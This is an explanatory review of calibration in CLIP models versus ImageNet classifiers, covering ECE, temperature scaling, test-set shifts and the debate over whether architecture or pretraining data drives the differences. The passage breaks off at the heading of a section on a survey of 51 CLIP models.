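# Are CLIP models better calibrated than ImageNet classifiers, and does pretraining data explain it?

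## What calibration means for an ImageNet classifier and for CLIP

An image classifier usually gives a probability, or confidence, along with its label. It is calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the labels it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Even a classifier with an accuracy of only 60 per cent can be perfectly calibrated. If a classifier gives every image a confidence of 99.9 per cent but labels only 95 per cent of them correctly, it is miscalibrated. Calibration matters whenever someone acts on the probabilities. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical system that refers low-confidence images to a physician, where a confident error would skip the human check.

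ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main dataset in computer vision. An ImageNet classifier is an image model trained on those labels to choose among 1,000 classes, either from scratch or by fine-tuning a model already trained on other data. OpenAI introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The name CLIP now also covers open reproductions by other groups.

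Some researchers report that CLIP's probabilities are more trustworthy than those of ImageNet classifiers. Others reply that this depends on which CLIP model is used, and they disagree about how much of any difference comes from the web data. The two kinds of model compute confidence differently, and much of the dispute depends on the details of how they do so.

### How each model arrives at a confidence

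An ImageNet classifier learns one scoring rule per class. The network turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$, and its last layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$ for each class $k$. The raw score for the class, its logit, is

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k .$$

The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}} .$$

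The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The whole classifier is trained on labelled ImageNet images. If training doubles all the weights and biases of its last layer, the logits double too, which raises the confidence but leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged.

CLIP has no last layer for ImageNet's classes. Each step of its training takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions (32,768 in OpenAI's runs), computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that the $N$ true pairs score high and the $N^2 - N$ false pairings score low. To classify images, Radford and colleagues write one prompt per class, such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector $t_k$. The image encoder turns the image into a vector $v(x)$. The logit is the cosine similarity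 of the two, multiplied by a learned number $s$, the logit scale:

$$z_k(x) = s \cdot \frac{v(x) \cdot t_k}{\lVert v(x) \rVert \, \lVert t_k \rVert} .$$

The model then applies the same softmax. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the task's labels. A new task needs only new prompts. OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

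The prompts are part of the classifier. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of ImageNet accuracy by putting the class name into the template instead of using the bare name, and a further 3.5 points by averaging the text vectors from 80 templates. Changing the wording changes the vectors $t_k$, and therefore the confidences, even though the weights of both encoders stay the same. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested five of OpenAI's models in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* and found that a single prompt generally gave lower accuracy than all 80 but also lower calibration error. A calibration figure for CLIP therefore applies to one checkpoint (one released set of trained weights) with one set of prompts.

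CLIP multiplies its cosine similarities by a learned logit scale before applying the softmax. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so without the scale, the top probability would be below 1 per cent even if the right class out of 1,000 had a similarity of 1 and every other class had −1. OpenAI's team stored the scale as $e^t$, with $t$ a learned parameter, started it at about 14, and capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Later papers, such as *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), write the scale as 100. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives its reciprocal, a learned "temperature" of 0.01.

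If an image's similarities to three class prompts are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22, then at a scale of 100 the logits are 30, 25 and 22, and the softmax gives the first class a probability of about 0.993. At a scale of 50, that probability is 0.909.

| Logit scale | Class with similarity 0.30 | Class with similarity 0.25 | Class with similarity 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 0.909 | 0.075 | 0.017 |
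| 14.3 (start of training) | 0.553 | 0.271 | 0.176 |

The predicted class is the same in every row. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) proves that multiplying all logits by a positive number preserves their order, and therefore the accuracy, while the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 as the number grows and towards uniform as it shrinks. At a given scale, the probabilities depend only on the differences between similarities. A lead of 0.05 over the runner-up gives odds of about 148 to 1 at a scale of 100 and about 12 to 1 at a scale of 50.

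The learned scale suits the task CLIP trained on, which is to pick the right caption out of a batch. Radford and colleagues liken each training step to a random classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example per class. Training never checks whether CLIP is right nine times in ten when it gives ImageNet prompts a probability of 0.9. An ImageNet classifier does train on ImageNet classification itself, and with unlimited data, a perfectly calibrated model minimizes the usual loss functions. But Minderer and colleagues point out that overfitting and a poor match between model and data break this guarantee in practice. Neither kind of model is guaranteed to be calibrated, so calibration has to be measured.

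### Calibration and its measures

The strictest definition concerns the whole list of probabilities. Write $f(X)$ for the vector of class probabilities that a model gives to a random image $X$, and $Y$ for the true class. The model is calibrated in the full sense if

$$P(Y = y \mid f(X) = p) = p_y \quad \text{for every probability vector } p \text{ and every class } y .$$

Collect all the images that receive a given vector, and the true classes among them must occur in just those proportions, down to the class in 700th place. With 1,000 classes no ordinary test set could settle that. Researchers therefore mostly test a weaker condition, top-label calibration, which concerns only the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and its confidence $\hat{p}$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state it as

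$$P(\hat{y} = Y \mid \hat{p} = c) = c \quad \text{for all } c \in [0,1] .$$

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless as a classifier. If it gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001, and the test set has the same number of images in each class, its confidence and accuracy are both 0.1%. Calibration figures are therefore meaningful only alongside accuracy figures.

A reliability diagram groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

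Expected calibration error (ECE) repairs that defect by weighting the bins. With $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr| ,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ the mean confidence. Lower is better, though the estimate shifts somewhat with the number and placement of the bins.

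Suppose that a model labels 1,000 images. On 600 of them its mean confidence is 0.90 and its accuracy 0.80; on the other 400 its mean confidence is 0.50 and its accuracy 0.55. With these two groups as the bins,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.80 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.55 - 0.50| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08 .$$

Papers often print this as 8 per cent. The absolute value signs hide something, however. The model is overconfident on the larger group and underconfident on the smaller one, and the ECE of 0.08 would be the same if both errors ran the other way. The confidence gap keeps the sign:

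$$\text{confidence gap} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} .$$

The same model has a mean confidence of 0.74 and an accuracy of 0.70, so its gap is +0.04. A positive gap means overconfidence on average, and a negative gap means underconfidence. The gap is smaller than the ECE because the errors in the two groups partly cancel. With bins like these, the ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap, and the two are equal only if no two bins err in opposite directions. Two models with the same ECE may need opposite corrections, which the gap shows and the ECE does not.

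Negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks at the probability that the model gave to the true class:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) .$$

NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In the three-class example, if the runner-up is the true class, the image contributes 5.0 to the sum at a scale of 100 and 2.6 at a scale of 50. If the top class is the true one, the image contributes 0.007 at a scale of 100 and 0.096 at a scale of 50. NLL needs no bins, but it falls when a model becomes more accurate as well as when it becomes better calibrated, so a model with a lower NLL is not necessarily better calibrated. Studies of CLIP often report both ECE and NLL, and the two can rank models differently.

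### Temperature scaling

Overall over- or underconfidence has a cheap remedy. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j(x)/T}} .$$

A $T$ above 1 softens the probabilities, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. $T$ is chosen to minimize NLL on held-out labelled images. Guo and colleagues fitted it on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested on the other half, while Minderer and colleagues fitted it on a fifth.

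A small example shows why minimising NLL finds a sensible temperature. Suppose ten held-out images all have the similarities 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22, and the top class is right for nine of them and the runner-up for the tenth. At CLIP's scale of 100, with $T = 1$, the confidence is 0.993 and the average NLL is 0.51. With $T = 2$, the confidence drops to 0.909, close to the true 90 per cent, and the NLL drops to 0.35. If the top class had been right all ten times, $T = 1$ would have given the lower NLL, 0.007 compared with 0.096 for $T = 2$.

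For zero-shot CLIP, temperature scaling amounts to replacing the logit scale $s$ with $s/T$. In the example, dividing a logit of $100 \times 0.30$ by 2 gives $50 \times 0.30$. Pretraining sets $s$ for matching captions, and temperature scaling then resets it for the task at hand using held-out images. Papers on CLIP call $1/s$ the temperature, while papers on calibration use the word for $T$, so saying that CLIP has "a learned temperature" does not mean that anyone has calibrated the model.

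A single temperature $T$ pushes all confidences in the same direction. In the example with 600 and 400 images, a $T$ above 1 would bring the overconfident group down towards its accuracy of 0.80 but push the underconfident group further below its accuracy of 0.55. Guo and colleagues found that this rarely matters much in practice. When they gave each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal, and the single temperature did better than the more flexible methods on most of their image datasets. They also assumed that the held-out and test images come from the same distribution, an assumption that is often deliberately dropped in later comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers.

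Temperature scaling also helps researchers compare models. Minderer and colleagues argue that simple over- or underconfidence, which may result from incidental factors such as training length, can hide more lasting differences between model families, so they report calibration both before and after scaling. Researchers disagree about whether to judge CLIP by its raw or rescaled confidences, and one of the main views relies on results after scaling.

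The current debate goes back to 2017, when Guo and colleagues reported that the neural networks of their day were poorly calibrated. A 2005 study had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an old five-layer network called LeNet had an ECE of 4.85 per cent, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but overconfident, with an ECE of 16.53 per cent. On ImageNet the ECE was 5.48 per cent for ResNet-152 and 6.28 per cent for DenseNet-161, another deep convolutional network, and temperature scaling cut these figures to 1.86 and 1.99 per cent. Their explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the NLL on those images further only by becoming more confident, and it is then also more confident on new images, some of which it gets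 wrong. In their experiments, calibration error rose with greater depth and width and with weaker regularisation, though they said they had not proved causation. For some years, people concluded from this work that more accurate networks are worse calibrated. CLIP, released in 2021, was one of several new kinds of model on which researchers could test that conclusion.

### The test sets, and the trouble with "in-distribution"

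Comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet classifiers rely on a few test sets, all built around ImageNet's classes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) distinguishes natural shifts, which come from real variation in lighting, location or how people collected the images, from synthetic shifts, which come from altering existing images by computer.

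| Test set | What it changes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Nothing: held-out images from the original collection | None, for an ImageNet classifier |
| ImageNet-V2 | New images, collected by closely following the original procedure | Natural |
| ImageNet-R | Style: art, cartoons, drawings, sculptures and other renditions | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Difficulty: images selected because a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet finds them hard | Natural images, adversarial selection |
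| ImageNet-Sketch | Style: sketches of ImageNet's classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-C | Image quality: blur, pixelation, compression and similar damage, at five severities | Synthetic |
| ObjectNet | Unusual camera views and object positions | Natural |

Even the mildest of these shifts lowers accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-V2, reports a significant drop on the new images, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Radford and colleagues note that a ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes on a collection of seven natural shifts as on ImageNet validation. The confidence gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so when accuracy falls, the gap stays the same only if mean confidence falls by the same amount.

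ImageNet-A consists of images that one particular ImageNet classifier got wrong, so it is not a neutral set for comparing similar classifiers with CLIP. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet cover only some of the 1,000 classes, so Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, keep only the logits for the classes that occur in each set. This changes confidences as well as predictions, because fewer classes share the probability. In the earlier example at scale 50, removing the third class raises the top probability from 0.909 to 0.924.

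Researchers commonly call ImageNet validation "in-distribution" and the other sets "out-of-distribution". These labels suit an ImageNet classifier, whose training and validation images come from the same collection, but zero-shot CLIP never trained on that collection. Radford and colleagues argued that a zero-shot model should therefore not be able to exploit patterns that hold only in ImageNet, but cautioned that it can still exploit misleading patterns that its pretraining data share with ImageNet.

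Images that are out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier may not be for CLIP. Open CLIP models are trained on subsets of LAION, a family of public web image-text datasets, containing 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M and ImageNet's training set for near duplicates of test images. They found near duplicates of 3.1 per cent of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, against 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet validation images, the figures were 0.14 per cent in LAION-400M and 2.67 per cent in ImageNet's training set. Sketches are therefore out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier but fairly ordinary for a CLIP model trained on LAION. CLIP was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training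 images, classifying 35 per cent correctly where LAION held nothing similar and up to 69 per cent where it held a duplicate.

Similarity between training and test images explains only part of CLIP's performance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without the LAION images that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet training image does, and accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall. But the makeup of the training data clearly matters for some shifts. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP's robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch varied with the mix of images in its training split, while its robustness on natural photographs stayed much the same because the filtering had left natural photographs in place.

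The choice of reference set can reverse a conclusion. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image-text pairs, on ImageNet-V2, a shifted test set. The YFCC models mostly did better than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did better when models were matched by accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the reference set matched the other group's training data.

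This evidence concerns accuracy, but the same worry applies to calibration. ImageNet validation images come from the training distribution of an ImageNet classifier but not from that of CLIP, so a temperature fitted on them is fitted in-distribution only for the classifier. Naming the images used to train a model, fit its temperature and test it is therefore more informative than saying "in-distribution".

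### Two questions that are easy to run together

Whether CLIP is better calibrated than ImageNet classifiers can depend on the choice of checkpoints, prompts, test set and metric, and on whether one rescales before measuring. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP "well-calibrated given its accuracy" on clean ImageNet images. Tu and colleagues, in *A Closer Look*, examined a wider range of CLIP models and concluded that they are not consistently better calibrated than ImageNet classifiers. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats the decision boundaries of zero-shot CLIP as "naturally well-calibrated" and adaptation as the cause of their miscalibration.

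Whether pretraining data explains any difference in calibration is a separate, harder question. CLIP and an ImageNet classifier differ in their training images, but also in loss function, use of a text encoder, logit scale and often image encoder architecture, so even a large and stable difference in ECE would not show which of these caused it. Conversely, data could strongly affect calibration among CLIP models even if CLIP models as a group were no better calibrated than ImageNet classifiers. Tu and colleagues name the source and quantity of training data as key factors, while Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains much of the difference between model families.

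Pretraining datasets differ in size, source and similarity to the test set, and these properties affect accuracy under distribution shift differently. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* rules out training set size as the reason for CLIP's robustness and attributes it mainly to the distribution the images come from. That result may not extend to calibration, which compares accuracy with confidence. The web images might explain how often CLIP is right on a sketch, while the loss function and the logit scale explain how confident it is.

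## The view that CLIP is well calibrated and that architecture matters more than data

Minderer and colleagues tested whether the poor calibration that Guo and colleagues had found in convolutional networks in 2017 was still typical of image models in 2021. CLIP was one of the new models they tested, and they concluded that it was "well-calibrated given its accuracy". They also argued that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explains why some kinds of model are better calibrated than others, and they suspected that architecture helps explain the difference.

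Minderer and colleagues never argue that CLIP is well calibrated because of its architecture rather than its data, though it is easy to combine the two conclusions that way. Their evidence about pretraining comes from models other than CLIP, and only some of it applies to CLIP.

### The 2021 comparison

The study tests each of 180 models from 16 families on 79 ImageNet-scale test sets. Models in the same family share a basic design and training method and differ mainly in size. Most of the analysis concerns seven of the families.

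| Family | Image network | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | None |
| BiT | ResNet (convolutional) | Labelled images, up to 300 million |
| ViT | Vision Transformer (not convolutional) | Large labelled datasets |
| MLP-Mixer | Fully connected layers (not convolutional) | Labelled images, 300 million or more |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
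| ResNeXt-WSL | ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet | Social media images with their hashtags |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 or ViT-B/32 | Web images with their captions |

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each layer combines only neighbouring parts of it. ViT cuts the image into patches and can combine information from any of them from the first layer. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with fully connected layers.

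Every model except CLIP was trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet's labelled images. CLIP made zero-shot predictions from the class names.

Minderer and colleagues used 20 per cent of the validation images (10,000) to fit a temperature for each model, and measured calibration on the other 40,000. They computed ECE with 100 equal-mass bins, sorting the predictions by confidence and dividing them into 100 groups of 400. They repeated the analysis with NLL and other versions of ECE and found similar relationships between the model families, though they warn that the ECE estimate has a bias that depends on a model's accuracy.

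Before any rescaling, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated compared with AlexNet and the 2017 networks, so higher accuracy no longer went with worse calibration as a general rule.

The finding that CLIP is well calibrated "given its accuracy" is relative to models of similar accuracy, and it leaves open how well calibrated CLIP is in absolute terms. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* later reported that zero-shot CLIP is miscalibrated, after measuring calibration across prompts, datasets and architectures. Both findings can be true, because a miscalibrated model can still have a lower ECE than others of similar accuracy.

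### The argument from Pareto sets

Minderer and colleagues compare families whose members differ in accuracy by plotting each model's classification error against its ECE. One model dominates another if it is better on both measures, but often neither dominates. For example, their smaller ViT is better calibrated than a larger one, with an ECE of 0.010 compared with 0.017, but less accurate, with an error of 19.4 per cent compared with 11.8 per cent. A set of models in which none dominates another is called a Pareto set, and it forms a curve on the plot along which higher accuracy comes with worse calibration.

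Most families trace such a curve as their models grow. The largest BiT model has a classification error 8 percentage points lower than the smallest and an ECE 0.009 higher. But a ViT has a lower ECE than a BiT network of the same accuracy. Making BiT larger or smaller only moves it along its own curve and never onto ViT's, so size cannot be the whole reason for the difference.

The argument depends on temperature scaling. Before scaling, the results for ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT overlap, because some models happen to be more overconfident than others. Once each model is scaled with its own fitted temperature, the families separate. Scaling also brings BiT into line with the ResNets that Guo and colleagues tested four years earlier. BiT had far more pretraining, so the agreement suggests that ResNets have a characteristic level of calibration that extra data changes little.

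ResNeXt-WSL is an exception to the pattern, since its larger models are both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues note the exception but don't explain it. Increasing model size in such a family doesn't simply trade calibration for accuracy, which somewhat weakens the claim that a model can't move off its family's curve by getting larger.

These calibration differences are small in practical terms. Minderer and colleagues compare the largest and smallest BiT models for a user who can either accept a prediction, with a penalty if it is wrong, or reject it for a fixed penalty. As long as the user rejects no more than 70 per cent of images, the more accurate model gives a lower total penalty than the better calibrated one, whatever the penalty for rejection. Comparisons within the other model families gave the same result. An ECE advantage of 0.01 may be informative about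 how a model works, but few users would give up several points of accuracy for it.

### Pretraining on 1.3 million to 300 million images

Size and pretraining were the two candidate explanations. BiT suited the test because the same ResNets were pretrained on three different datasets: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300, a Google dataset with about 18,000 classes. All the models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues report the ECE after temperature scaling for a small model, R50x1 (50 layers, standard width), and a much larger one, R101x3 (101 layers, three times the width).

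| Pretraining dataset | Images | ECE of R50x1 | ECE of R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

They describe this as a 300-fold increase in data, though their own figures give about 230-fold. Accuracy rose with each step, especially for the larger models, while the small model's ECE did not change. They call the overall result "essentially unchanged", which slightly understates the change in the larger model, whose ECE fell by 0.0075, or about a quarter, between ImageNet-21k and JFT-300. That drop is about as big as the difference between the two ViT models above. But the same model's ECE had risen at the previous step, so the figures show no steady trend with more data.

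Regardless of its pretraining dataset, BiT ranked above SimCLR and below ViT and MLP-Mixer on accuracy and calibration together. Three of the four MLP-Mixer models were also trained on JFT-300, the dataset in the table's last row, so comparing them with BiT holds the pretraining data fixed, and BiT still did worse. This is better evidence than the table for the view that architecture matters more than data, since two families trained on the same images and labels differed in calibration.

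The models in the table, however, differ in training length as well as in the amount of data. In an appendix, Minderer and colleagues separate the two. They pretrained new BiT models on subsets of JFT-300 and ImageNet-21k, first varying the number of images while keeping the number of training steps constant, then doing the reverse. Each run completed its own learning-rate schedule, so the short runs were not long runs stopped early. The number of images had little consistent effect on calibration. Longer training lowered the classification error and slightly raised the ECE. For one pair of R101x3 models, longer training reduced the error from 23.2 to 17.6 per cent and raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

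A larger model has that same trade-off, so longer training also moves a model along its family's curve. Neither model size, dataset size nor training length fully explains the differences in calibration, and two non-convolutional families rank at the top for calibration. Minderer and colleagues therefore "speculate" that architecture plays an important part, particularly convolution's built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that architecture is "a major determinant".

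This argument by elimination works only if the list of candidates is complete. The list leaves out the kind of labels, the loss function, data augmentation and the other training choices, and families differ in all of these as well as in architecture.

### Evidence from 523 ImageNet classifiers

A larger survey supports the finding about CLIP but complicates the one about architecture. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, evaluated 523 pretrained ImageNet models from two public code libraries and found that CLIP tends to be well calibrated. Their best CLIP model had an ECE of 1.3 per cent, lower than 96 per cent of the models tested. CLIP models generally beat others of similar size, except ViTs.

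Galil and colleagues present the 1.3 per cent figure under a heading about zero-shot CLIP, but both it and the 96 per cent figure come from a model that is not zero-shot. The model has a ViT-B/32 image encoder and a linear probe, which is a logistic regression trained on CLIP's image features. Its confidences therefore come from a layer fitted to labelled examples, not from class prompts and the logit scale, which makes it an ImageNet classifier built on CLIP. The general trend did hold for the zero-shot models, and adding a probe made the calibration of some of them worse.

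Among the nine zero-shot CLIP models, larger models tended to be worse calibrated. The rank correlation between parameter count and good calibration was −0.8, where −1 would mean that every larger model was worse calibrated. This matches the trend Minderer and colleagues describe for most families, but across the whole survey the direction depended on the family. Larger models tended to be better calibrated in XCiT, a type of transformer, where the correlation was +0.94, and worse calibrated in the convolutional RegNetY, where it was −0.86. These figures are without temperature scaling, which may partly explain the disagreement with the 2021 study. Even so, ResNeXt-WSL now looks less like the only exception.

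The survey mostly agrees with Minderer and colleagues on the amount of pretraining data. Galil and colleagues compared eight pairs of ViTs. The models in each pair had the same architecture and training, except that one was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They report "only a slight improvement" of 0.01 in ECE, but they do not state the unit, and whether the improvement is slight depends on it. If 0.01 is a fraction, the improvement is one percentage point, which is more than any step in the BiT table.

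Galil and colleagues' second argument does not depend on the unit. Some ViTs were the best calibrated models in the survey, while others with the same architecture were unremarkable. Pretraining was neither necessary nor sufficient for good calibration, since one of the successful training procedures used none and one of the unsuccessful ones included ImageNet-21k. Neither the choice of optimiser nor advanced data augmentation separated the two groups. Galil and colleagues give batch size as the one remaining possible explanation, since it was 4,096 in every successful procedure compared and 2,048 or less in the rest, but they doubt that a factor of two could account for so large a difference. Two other settings in their table divide the groups just as cleanly. All three successful procedures used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and none of the others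 did. The successful procedures also had a shorter warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises. With only seven procedures to compare, none of these settings can be singled out as the cause.

So neither the amount of data nor the architecture explains which ViTs are well calibrated. If being a transformer were enough, all the ViTs would be well calibrated.

The clearest effect of training in the survey came from distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). Galil and colleagues again compared pairs that differed only in the method under test. Distillation improved ECE more than ImageNet-21k pretraining, adversarial training, or training with weak or partial labels. It helped even when the teacher was much worse calibrated than the student ended up, so students cannot simply have copied good calibration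 from their teachers. Why distillation helps is an open question, but it shows that a change in training method can shift calibration while the architecture stays the same. It does not explain CLIP's calibration, because CLIP learned from captions and not from a teacher's probabilities.

### Convolutional and non-convolutional networks

The 2021 study suggested that networks without convolutions are better calibrated. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tested this with newer models. It added ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with much of its design and training taken from transformers, and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within shifting windows of the image. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the labelled data were the same throughout. The figures below are for clean ImageNet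 images, without temperature scaling.

| Model | Convolutional? | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | No | 78.0 | 1.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | No | 84.4 | 1.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Yes | 86.3 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 85.5 | 2.9 |
| BiT-R50x1 | Yes | 74.0 | 3.5 |
| Swin-L | No | 85.8 | 5.5 |
| Swin-B | No | 84.7 | 8.4 |
| BiT-R152x4 | Yes | 78.2 | 9.4 |

ViT is still the best calibrated, as Minderer and colleagues would expect. But both ConvNeXt models are better calibrated than both Swin models at similar accuracy, and the two types of transformer, ViT and Swin, differ more in calibration than ViT and ConvNeXt do. So convolution doesn't separate the better-calibrated models from the worse ones, though a narrower feature of the architecture or some part of the training recipe might.

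Pinto and colleagues also found that routine choices, such as how images are preprocessed, can affect calibration more than the model family does. When they changed the preprocessing for one BiT model, its ECE fell from 5.1 to 1.2 per cent and its accuracy rose from 75.9 to 82.0 per cent. An ECE from one study therefore depends on such choices as well as on the architecture.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) makes the same point with ConvNeXt. It reports an ECE of 9.4 per cent for a ConvNeXt-B that was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet set and fine-tuned on ImageNet. That is over three times the figure Pinto and colleagues obtained for a model of the same name and similar training. The studies bin their predictions differently, but this is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Different checkpoints or image preparation are more likely reasons.

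Hekler and colleagues tested whether the 2021 conclusions hold for newer models and found that the ranking of architectures depends on whether calibration is measured before or after temperature scaling. Before scaling, ViT was much better calibrated than ConvNeXt, with an ECE of 0.038 against 0.094. After scaling, ConvNeXt was slightly better, at 0.016 against 0.021, because most of its original error was underconfidence, which a single temperature can remove. Minderer and colleagues had argued that the lasting differences between model families appear after scaling, and by that standard ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was better calibrated than ViT. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models on four sets of medical images, the convolutional networks were better calibrated on all four.

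Hekler and colleagues do not claim to know why. Architecture, pretraining data and training method all changed together in the newer models, and they say that separating these factors would take large, controlled training runs, which they did not attempt. The 2021 study has the same limit, because it mostly compared models that other groups had already trained in their own ways.

### From labelled images to image-text pairs

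Even if Minderer and colleagues are right that pretraining on more labelled images leaves BiT's calibration unchanged, CLIP's calibration could still depend on its data. The BiT experiments varied how many labelled images a model saw, but not where image-text pairs came from, how well captions described their images, or which kinds of picture the collection contained.

Fine-tuning is another reason for caution. Each BiT model was fine-tuned on the same ImageNet labels, and Minderer and colleagues then fitted its temperature on ImageNet images. Both steps could erase much of pretraining's effect on its confidence. Zero-shot CLIP is not fine-tuned, and its prompt vectors and logit scale come from pretraining on image-text pairs, so a change in those pairs could affect its confidence much more directly.

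The 2021 results suggest that architecture doesn't explain every difference in calibration. SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets, and ResNeXt is a close relative. SimCLR, which pretrained without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL, which pretrained on hashtags, tended to be worse calibrated than supervised ResNets of similar accuracy. One ResNeXt-WSL model had an error rate 3 percentage points lower than a ViT-B/32 but an ECE 0.03 higher. Among the ResNet-type networks, then, calibration varied with the kind of supervision. Even if the amount of pretraining data is unimportant, its content or the way a model learns from it can matter a good deal.

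These two families also show that neither noisy web data nor a contrastive loss guarantees good calibration. One family was pretrained on social media images with hashtags, which are about as close to CLIP's web images and captions as anything in the study. The other, SimCLR, trains with a contrastive loss, as CLIP does, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. Both comparisons are imperfect because these families were fine-tuned on ImageNet and zero-shot CLIP was not.

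Minderer and colleagues include only two CLIP checkpoints, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a ViT-B/32, and draw the same conclusion about both. This fits poorly with the idea that CLIP owes its calibration to a non-convolutional design. OpenAI trained both checkpoints on the same private dataset, known as WIT, so comparing them cannot show how training data affects CLIP's calibration. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) raises this objection, noting that earlier reports of good calibration rest mainly on models trained on WIT. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on different subsets of LAION can differ in calibration even when their accuracy is similar.

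## The view that CLIP's calibration depends on its training data

Minderer and colleagues tested only OpenAI's CLIP models. Later studies added CLIP models that other groups had trained on public data, and some of those were worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. On this view, whether a CLIP model is better or worse calibrated than an ImageNet classifier depends largely on its training data. The evidence that calibration varies among CLIP models is much stronger than the evidence that training data causes the variation.

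### A survey of 51 CLIP models

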